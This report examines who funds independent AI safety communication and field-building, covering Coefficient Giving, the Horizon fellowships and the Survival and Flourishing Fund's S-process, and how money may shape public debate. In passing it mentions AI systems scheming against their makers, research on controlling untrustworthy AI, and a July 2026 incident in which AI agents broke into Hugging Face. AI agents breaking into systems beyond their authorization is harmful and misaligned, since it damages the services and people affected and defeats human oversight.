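# Who pays for independent AI safety communication and field-building, and how the money shapes public understanding

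## Where the money comes from and how it can affect what is said

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. People in the field also fund its growth through courses, fellowships, events, career grants and media, which they call field-building. Some of that money supports independent communicators, people and groups who explain or argue about AI risk in public and do not work for an AI company. A small number of wealthy donors pay for most of this, and readers, viewers and small donors pay for some of the rest. This raises the question of whether the people who pay also influence what the public hears.

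The work depends on gifts because its benefits are hard to sell. If a research result or a documentary lowers the chance of a catastrophe, everyone gains whether or not they paid for it, so few people have a reason to pay. AI companies employ safety researchers, but a communicator on a company's payroll is not independent of it. Governments contribute modestly, mostly to technical research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's donors, lists a US government programme, AI Forge, that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of just over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither programme funds public communication about AI safety.

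### The forms the money takes

A general support grant lets the recipient spend the money as it chooses, while a project grant pays for a stated piece of work. An organisation with general support can change what it says without asking the donor. In 2025, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million of general support over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work. By contrast, the Foresight Institute's 2026 call for proposals required grantees to publish everything they made as open source and capped overheads at 10 per cent. The institute also strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hubs.

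In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a person, the regrantor, who makes grants on their own judgment. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 such grants by 22 regrantors on its platform, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each. Regranting is attractive because regrantors can act quickly and are willing to back people whom a large foundation has not yet noticed. In a 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund pointed to the research group Timaeus, which started on $143,000 from four people in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution, an organisation that won $160 million from Coefficient. The appeal picked out successes, so it does not show how many early grants led nowhere.

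A pooled fund combines money from several donors under one set of managers. The Astralis Foundation, for example, draws on more than a dozen donors and says no single one dominates. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Longview Philanthropy recommends grants to wealthy individuals, who then pay for them, and it looks for advisory clients who can give at least $1 million a year.

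Small donors mostly give through platforms or directly to a group, and a larger funder sometimes matches what they give. AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers start research, told supporters that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match each dollar until the end of March 2026, with up to $50,000 of matching money left. Matching makes a small gift go further, and it also steers small donors towards recipients that a large donor has already picked. Subscriptions and advertising differ from donations because the payer is buying something and can stop at any time.

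In the United States, a group's legal form also limits its political activity. A 501(c)(3) organisation, named after a section of the tax code, can receive tax-deductible gifts but may not back candidates for office and may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Most foundation money therefore goes to 501(c)(3) groups. INCITE! Women of Color Against Violence's *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded* (2007) describes how US social justice groups had largely adopted this form since the late 1970s to qualify for foundation grants, until activists had trouble imagining any other structure. It gives the example of a group that lost a promised Ford Foundation grant and quickly replaced the money with house parties, phone calls and T-shirt sales. Those methods replaced one grant to one group, but it is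 harder to picture them raising the sums involved in AI safety.

### The main funders

The table lists the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin as of 1 November 2026. The last column shows which accept general applications, rather than approaching people themselves or inviting proposals on a set theme.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
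| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz; formerly Open Philanthropy | $409M | $1,000M | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden | No figure | $100M | No |
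| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds funded by Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, announced in July 2026 | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | No |
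| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | No figure | about $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |
| **Sum of the column** | | **about $566M** | **about $1,852M** | |

The columns add up to roughly $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient supplies more than half of each. Both totals are rough estimates. The largest problem is Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026, its planned allocation for all catastrophic risks, including those unrelated to AI. Its 2025 figure is narrower and covers only published grants from two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more generally, so comparing the columns exaggerates growth. Without Coefficient, the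 total still rises from about $157 million to about $852 million, but two of the remaining rows have no 2025 figure, and Astralis was certainly giving money before 2026.

Many of the 2026 entries are also intentions or guesses. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. The figures for BlueDot and Manifund are full-year projections based on ten months of grants.

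Donors announce money at different stages, which makes headline totals easy to misread. Manifund cites a report that by late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved agreements for more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. A news story could report any of these figures as the amount the foundation "gave".

Some dollars are counted twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants. Manifund rightly judges that this changes little. If every dollar in the BlueDot and Manifund rows were a repeat, the 2026 total would fall by about 1 per cent. A bigger qualification is that the thirteen rows are not independent sources of money, because donors overlap. Moskovitz and Tuna are the main source of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz also funded $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's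 main 2026 round and helped pay for the first round at Lightcone Commons. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that pays online creators among others, although it listed about $7 million in grants for 2025.

### From a few private donors to the FTX collapse

The field began before any of this money existed. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. He first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system more capable than people at any mental task, and turned to its dangers in 2005. A small group of private donors kept the institute running, the most important of whom was the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that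 company's first investor, which began the link between safety money and the AI industry.

Larger donors stayed away at first. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said in 2011 that he would not recommend a grant to MIRI, even though he agreed with many of its most controversial views. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) attributes this to his knowing little about AI and to the fact that few people who should know more had endorsed the institute. By 2015 he had changed his mind. After informal conversations with researchers and investors, he concluded that no established academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than the staff at MIRI and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

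Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute that same year. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, started a programme on AI risk in 2016, and Campos and Schiff put its grants for the field at $330 million by 2023. The money paid for courses, fellowships, conferences, academic posts and many new organisations. Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to the company OpenAI, and people in the field still argue about the result. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous technology. Defenders, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over its attention to safety. The dispute depends on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

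A second very large donor appeared in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out where money does the most good. He had promised to give away his wealth, which Fortune (2022) put at more than $22 billion at its peak. His FTX Future Fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns*. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's whole staff resigned. They warned that the fund would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised.

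Some grantees had hired people expecting money that never came. Others had already spent their grants and now feared that FTX would demand the money back, since US law lets a bankrupt company reclaim certain payments made in the 90 days before it filed and, in some circumstances, in the two years before. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that no grantee had yet received a formal demand, but FTX had until November 2024 to make one. Grantees facing a possible demand could not safely spend the money they had left.

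Open Philanthropy invited grantees stranded by the collapse of FTX to apply to it for help. The offer was useful to them, but it also left more of the field relying on one donor. Campos and Schiff take the episode as a warning that any movement funded by a few rich people takes on those people's risks. Those risks include disgrace, and Fortune noted that the collapse had cast doubt on effective altruism itself. Groups that had never taken money from FTX therefore had to explain themselves too.

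### Four ways that funding can affect speech

Losing a donor, as happened with FTX, is a separate problem from a donor influencing what recipients say. Research on older movements is the best guide to that influence. Money can affect what is said through the donor's choice of recipients, the conditions on a grant, what recipients keep quiet about, and what the donor measures.

Donors can change how a movement sounds without pressuring anyone, simply by choosing which groups to fund. If they prefer moderate groups, those groups grow, and the movement as a whole sounds more moderate even though no one in it has changed their message. Sociologists have a related idea called channeling. Clément (2017), in *State Funding for Human Rights Activism*, describes it as the theory that outside funding leads activism into more structured and less militant forms, without taking it over. Jenkins, Carmichael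 and colleagues (2017), in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, tested the pattern on US foundation grants between 1961 and 2000. Foundations favoured older environmental groups and groups that avoided protest, and more than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients. The environmental justice movement and other alternative currents together received just over 5 per cent in 2000. The pattern doesn't show whether groups gave up protest to win grants or foundations picked groups that had never protested, but the public would have seen much the same movement in either case.

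Radicals may affect which groups donors fund even when nobody funds the radicals. Lecture slides titled *Organizational Issues* (2014) summarise a study of funding for Black organisations in the United States, which found that funding for moderates rose between 1950 and 1970. The study's interpretation is that radicals' militancy made donors more willing to fund moderates. The timing fits, but American politics and incomes also changed a great deal in those twenty years.

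AI safety donors mostly find recipients through their own searches. The six funders in the table that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8 per cent of the column total. Coefficient also runs open calls for particular kinds of work, so that figure understates how much funding is open to applicants. Changes in funding have coincided with changes in ideas before. Campos and Schiff describe a shift after 2015, away from MIRI's view that the technical problem is extremely hard and that AI may advance suddenly, and towards the views of a less pessimistic group with closer ties to AI companies. They add that Open Philanthropy's funding let it express its strategic preferences through many channels. Research results and new companies also contributed to the shift, so grants can explain only part of it.

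Conditions are easier to see because someone usually writes them down. The best-known historical case is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). In its early decades its top priority was lynching and mob violence, but it later became famous for its lawsuits against segregated schools. Megan Ming Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights*, attributes the change to a donor. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money, and a foundation called the Garland Fund offered it the largest gift in its history on condition that it work on education. Francis calls this "movement capture". She read both organisations' archives and coded the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 to compare how often the board discussed violence, labour, education and voting. She expects funders to have the most influence over young organisations, when other donors are scarce or finances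 are shaky. Much of AI safety has fit that description at some point.

*Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) summarises an exchange in which the legal historian John Fabian Witt interprets the same history the opposite way. Witt argues that the association's leaders quietly directed the fund's money towards plans they already had. Counting topics in the minutes can show when the agenda changed, but not who wanted the change. Establishing that requires evidence of what the recipients meant to do before they were offered the money, as does any claim that a donor has bought a communicator's opinions.

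What funding keeps people from saying is harder to study, because an argument that nobody makes leaves no record. Taillandier and colleagues found one person willing to describe this, a computer science professor who said he stayed away from AI safety research because he would lose his funding and could support fewer students. This is the opposite of the usual accusation, since ordinary research funders were discouraging him from taking up the subject. Campos and Schiff worry instead that donors with friends in the AI industry might decline to fund work that would look hostile to it, but they offer this as a possibility and document no refused grant. Firmer evidence would be people whose public positions changed soon after their income did.

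How donors measure success affects what recipients say, because recipients learn what donors count. Environmental donors can look at carbon emissions, water quality or the number of species in a forest. Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety has no comparable measures, because no one can tell who prevented a catastrophe that never happened, so donors rely on indirect signs. Taillandier and colleagues show how much the alternatives depend on judgment. Effective altruist donors usually rank causes by importance, by how far money could help, and by how neglected they are, but when they took up AI safety they relied on intuition about its enormous potential value.

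When funders judge work by what they can count, work that is hard to count can lose funding even if it is effective. An article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that grassroots organising received a steady 3 per cent of funding each year from 2011 to 2019, even while more grantmakers praised it, and links donors' hesitation to the way they evaluate such work. A funder of AI safety communication can count video views, course completions and job placements within months. Finding out whether anyone understands the risk better takes longer and costs more.

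## Coefficient Giving: what happens when one funder dominates

Coefficient Giving began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away their fortune. They started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalls that they set up a research project with GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky had helped to found, instead of hiring their own staff. The project was called GiveWell Labs, then Open Philanthropy, and since November 2025 it has been called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures still has no employees. Coefficient's staff look into possible grants, and the couple's money pays for most of the grants the staff recommend.

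Tuna says the latest name marks a change towards serving many donors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation gave over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from people other than the couple. Those figures cover all of the dozen or so causes it supports, including AI safety, malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform.

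### How it chooses grants

Most of Coefficient's AI grants start with its own staff, who look for gaps and approach people who might fill them. It also runs open calls. The one closest to public communication, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers books, newsletters, documentaries, YouTube videos and podcasts, as well as courses, events and career advice. Individuals and organisations can apply at any time, and Coefficient expects to decide most cases within three months. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a summary for the university's researchers, puts Coefficient's average grant at about $300,000, although sizes vary widely.

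The wording of the call suggests what Coefficient rewards. It asks for thoughtful, evidence-based discussion. Its hypothetical projects include a documentary that weighs arguments for and against the possibility of AI systems scheming against their makers, and a book about life before and after transformative AI that does not dwell only on bad outcomes. A YouTuber who explains a disputed question fits this description more easily than a campaigner who wants a law passed.

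People working on AI policy had a similar route until 25 January 2026, when Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance so that staff could spend more time finding gaps themselves. In its guidance, Coefficient told applicants that familiarity with its perspective would probably improve their chances, but added that many strong applicants would disagree with its staff. It also set a higher bar for general support than for project grants, and expected recipients' plans to stay close to their past successes. A group hoping for renewal therefore has a reason not to change direction.

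A typical Coefficient Giving grant now requires approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to the funder's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up to draw mathematicians into AI safety. This speed spares grantees a wait of months, but fewer colleagues check each judgment.

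### A smaller share of a larger total

According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient gave $409 million of about $566 million in 2025, or 72 per cent. In 2026 it is expected to give $1 billion of $1.852 billion, or 54 per cent. Its share falls even though its own giving more than doubles, because the other funders' combined total is expected to grow more than fivefold.

Both percentages are approximate. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2026 instead of the expected $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent. The missing figures in the 2025 column probably make that year's share a little too high.

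Coefficient also reports its funding under more than one definition. Manifund treats the $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, but Coefficient Giving said in September that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building alone. By that definition, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Using $351 million instead of the table's $409 million lowers the 2025 share only to 69 per cent. Some of the $1 billion will reach grantees after 2026, because commitments can run for several years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years.

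The percentages are a rough measure of how much of the field's money depends on the judgment of one organisation's staff. They do not measure how much comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, because other donors give through Coefficient and Moskovitz also gives elsewhere.

Coefficient's public grants database, where outsiders have to start if they want to know what the money buys, is incomplete. When Manifund updated its bulletin on 1 November 2026, the database listed about $287 million in grants for the year from the two relevant funds. Coefficient says it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August alone. The missing entries include the $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

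The gap for 2025 is much smaller. The main AI fund lists $324 million, while Coefficient says it committed $351 million. Most of the 2026 shortfall is therefore probably due to delay, but outsiders cannot yet check which organisations and ideas gained most from the year's expansion.

### From funding a field to founding organisations

Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants in 2015, when there were few organisations to support, and it gave recipients a lot of freedom to try different approaches. Berger cites MATS, a research training programme, as one example of success. MATS was a student side project when it received its first $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes about 100 at a time.

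Berger also discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. This illustrates how close funders and grantees can be in a small field, though it does not make any grant improper. The growth of MATS is good evidence that early grants can build a lasting institution, but weaker evidence that the field has made AI safer, because the number of people working on a problem is a poor measure of whether they are solving it.

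The whole field's budget can change within months when the leaders of one organisation change their forecast. Coefficient's giving to technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after it published a detailed call for proposals. In March 2026, Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff might spend their time helping to create new organisations. By September, Coefficient expected its commitments to AI safety, security and field-building to nearly triple. It said that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that it wanted organisations to be ready for a wave of new donors.

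Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened on 9 September 2026, gives the funder a larger role in deciding which organisations exist. It invites people to found AI safety organisations, and Coefficient has published a list of the ones it would like to see. New projects can receive $200,000 to $2 million at first, then $2 million to $20 million, and eventually $20 million to $200 million or more. Coefficient is setting up a network of talent scouts and offering a bounty to people who refer successful founders. It particularly hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies, and thinks many of them could have more impact by starting their own projects. It rejects submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI.

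Six months earlier, Berger had said he wanted his staff to take responsibility for whole problems, but he worried that a funder working this way can come to think it has all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". Tailwind is too new for anyone to know whether that will happen. A founder who picks an idea from Coefficient's list and has no other donor will find it hard to disagree with Coefficient about what the organisation is for.

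### The Horizon fellowships

Coefficient's influence in Washington, where it helped place staff in government, has drawn the most press attention. In 2022 Open Philanthropy incubated a fellowship for people with technical skills who wanted to work in US policy, and provided almost $3 million for the first class. Remco Zwetsloot ran the programme and then turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He had previously worked at a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy.

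Zwetsloot explained how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how policy is made. They then talk to government offices and think tanks until both sides agree on a match, and Horizon pays for them to work there full time for a year or two. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. Zwetsloot kept salaries well below those in the technology industry to attract people willing to stay in government afterwards. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way.

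Open Philanthropy published the names and placements of the 15 fellows in the first class. Ten of them went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. Five worked on biosecurity and the rest on AI. One of the AI fellows, who had worked for the chip company Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich.

A year later the fellows had become more prominent because Congress was working out how to regulate AI. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report for Fortune. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping majority leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator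 Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had proposed licences for AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments, and for two committees involved in writing AI rules.

Critics told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network drawing Congress towards long-term dangers and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Many also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. That same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Moskovitz and others were funding several new AI policy groups in the capital, most of them linked to effective altruism. A senator's adviser could therefore be paid with Moskovitz's money while reading research he had also funded.

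Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to achieve particular policy outcomes. He also said its relationship with Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning. This claim is less convincing for the first class than for later ones, because Open Philanthropy had introduced the first class on its website as "our fellows".

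Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly" is too strong, because the programme's funder had published the first fellows' names. A complaint about disclosure is still fair, since a voter who contacts a Senate office won't learn from a list on a foundation's website that a private donor is paying the aide who replies.

Two years later, a second investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), found the fellows in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones. It also reported that two fellows had worked on export controls on advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not reply when the newspaper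 asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress. That description does not fit the work on export controls very well, because those controls limit what chip companies can sell. Some fellows had also published essays against heavy regulation and against the apocalyptic arguments of some effective altruists. People in the AI safety community have asked whether Horizon's fellows care about extinction risk at all.

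Horizon's accounts show that it depends substantially but not completely on Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on US tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings do not show who originally gave it.

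The fellowship seems to achieve its stated aim of bringing people into government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Some would surely have found such jobs anyway, since Horizon selects people who want them. On the charge of influence, the reporting establishes that one donor's money helped put people close to important decisions, but it does not identify a bill or rule that changed because a fellow was there.

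### Dependence and what goes unsaid

Some limits on what Coefficient will fund are public. Its AI policy call excluded work with no major bearing on global catastrophes, so a group concerned with biased hiring software would have needed another donor. Other limits are disputed. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with AI companies. Coefficient has tried to remove a possible financial motive by giving away, by default, any equity it acquires in AI companies, but this doesn't address Elmore's concern about access.

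Reputation matters to the funder too. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger concedes that "being weird is a cost", but he thinks philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority support. He also says that the effective altruist label now carries a lot of baggage, although Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. His answers suggest that embarrassment counts against a grant without ruling it out, but they do not show how often it is the deciding factor.

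A funder can also narrow a debate without refusing anyone funding, if the people it supports mostly learn from one another. In the ethnography *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how people in the field come to share beliefs across four settings: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might enter through a career adviser, learn from a forum which questions matter, and then compete for a prize by answering them. All four settings draw on ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk, which members carry into companies, universities and policy organisations.

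An ethnography of this kind can show how agreement spreads, but not that the shared beliefs are wrong or that grants produced them. Any small field develops close networks. A more practical worry is that close colleagues may not check each other's work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Nine of the ten did discuss the limits of their findings. With so small a sample, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Navaie thinks such checks are also limited in mainstream AI research, so it is hard to blame safety donors in particular. Still, Coefficient could afford to fund many more replications.

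There is little direct evidence of self-censorship. The press accounts of Horizon concern access and conflicts of interest, and neither Lazzaro nor the Washington Examiner names anyone who dropped an argument to keep a grant. The pressure to self-censor probably depends on how many other donors a group has. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by an AI safety research organisation, lists Coefficient first among the organisation's main supporters, which also include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A group with several main supporters can survive a disagreement with one of them more easily than a group with a single large grant.

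Berger defends Coefficient by arguing that the alternative to its money was often no money. He told Smith that the infrastructure Redwood belongs to "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Governments move slowly and have struggled to keep staff in their own AI safety institutes, and he does not think companies should regulate themselves. He adds that regulators could later hire the experts philanthropy has trained. Redwood is a good example for him because OpenAI brought it in to help analyse the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face.

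The defence is convincing for the early years, when few other donors took the subject seriously. It is weaker for 2026, when other funders expect to give about $850 million. The critics' main concern also remains, because a group that owes its existence to one donor has the most to lose by offending that donor.

More donors would reduce this dependence only if they made their own funding choices. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient staff member, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. The author argues that most of that money is held up because only a tiny number of advisers can find and vet projects. A recruiter has reason to emphasise the shortage, but Coefficient is one of those advisers and is seeking donors who can give more than $250,000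 a year. If new donors follow its recommendations, its staff could end up directing more of the field's money even as Moskovitz and Tuna supply less of it.

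## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: grants by combined judgments

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits up to a dozen part-time evaluators for each round, rather than keeping a large grantmaking staff as Coefficient does. Software combines the evaluators' opinions into a list of recommended grants. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and founding engineer of Skype, has been the fund's main funder since it began in 2019. According to Manifund, the fund has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants.

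The money comes with few formal conditions. Every grant listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is for general support, although some recipients must spend it on a named team within a larger organisation. Recipients include the AI Futures Project ($2.0 million), which publishes forecasts of AI development, and CivAI ($600,000), which demonstrates AI risks to the public.

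### How the S-process works

The "S" in S-Process stands for simulation. Tallinn designed the procedure with four others, including Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs it.

Applicants usually need a speculation grant to be considered in the main round. This is a faster award that guarantees consideration and lets a project start before the round ends. About 40 people, chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund, can each give roughly $400,000 to $500,000 in these grants. Evaluators can also add an application themselves, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes this as rare, so most projects need the support of at least one of these people.

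Evaluators then draw a curve for each application they assess, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curves usually fall, because a small group's first $50,000 may pay its only employee, while its second million may go unspent. Evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves as they go. Funders also draw curves, showing how much they value letting each evaluator direct another dollar.

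The software uses all these curves to simulate how the money would be spent. In the central calculation, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, participants take turns giving to whichever opportunity they value most at that point. Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated for the fund four times, admits that people can game this to some extent. For example, an evaluator might hide their enthusiasm for a popular applicant and hope that others will pay, though he thinks the other participants would notice.

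In an invented example of this effect, a funder has $200,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $100,000. The applicants are a training course, a newsletter and a stage play about AI. The table shows how much each evaluator values a dollar given to each applicant. Neither sees any value in giving an applicant more than $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana: first $50,000 | Ana: second $50,000 | Ben: first $50,000 | Ben: second $50,000 |
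|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Newsletter | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Play | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Ana and Ben take turns giving $50,000. Ana starts with the course, which she values at 10, and Ben chooses the play, which he also values at 10. Ana then chooses a first payment to the newsletter, at 9, over a second payment to the course, at 8. Ben's best remaining option is the second payment to the course, at 6. The course ends up with $100,000, and the newsletter and the play receive $50,000 each.

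A committee that averaged the two sets of scores would have rejected the play. The first $50,000 for the play averages 5, less than both payments to the course (9 and 7) and both to the newsletter (8 and 6). Under the S-process, Ben can pay for the play from his own share even though Ana isn't interested in it. He would still fund it if the funder cut his share to $50,000, because he would spend that money on the play first.

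The fund intends this result. A summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that excite everyone. The software also adds a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of all the real evaluators' curves, and the fund publishes how much each applicant receives from it.

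The 2025 results suggest that the procedure works as designed. The fund divides its evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two specialised groups of three, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. Of the 88 recommendations that year, 30 were funded entirely by one track and got nothing from the simulated average. The research group PIBBSS got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track. An averaging committee might still have funded some of these groups, because a further grant to a group counts for less in the simulated average once other evaluators have funded it. The published figures also do not show whether one person or all three in a track wanted a particular grant.

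### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in its 2026 Main Round, across 115 grants to 114 organisations. Tallinn agreed to fund $34.10 million of it and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The fund had several funders in 2023, but Tallinn was the only one in 2024 and 2025. His 2026 contribution is close to the $34.33 million recommended for 2025, so virtually all the growth came from Moskovitz.

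Manifund recorded these figures on 15 October and repeated them in its 1 November update. They are about $1.4 million lower than two weeks earlier, and the fund warns that details may change again. Some of the recommended money may also not be paid out. In 2025, 28 per cent of it took the form of matching pledges, which recipients collect only if other donors give too. Applicants who agreed to a matching pledge received a boost in the calculation.

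| Who recommended the money | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 evaluators) | $6–12M | $14.97M | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track (3) | $2–4M | $13.99M | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track (3) | $2–4M | $1.80M | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Simulated average | None | $3.58M | None | $10.40M |
| **Total** | **$10–20M** | **$34.33M** | **$14–28M** | **$63.13M** |

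In the table, the $31.22 million for the Freedom Track is the amount that track's evaluators recommended, not the total for projects about freedom. Evaluators in every track can support any eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million, while applications marked only for that track received $1.11 million. Another $10.71 million went to applications marked for both freedom and fairness.

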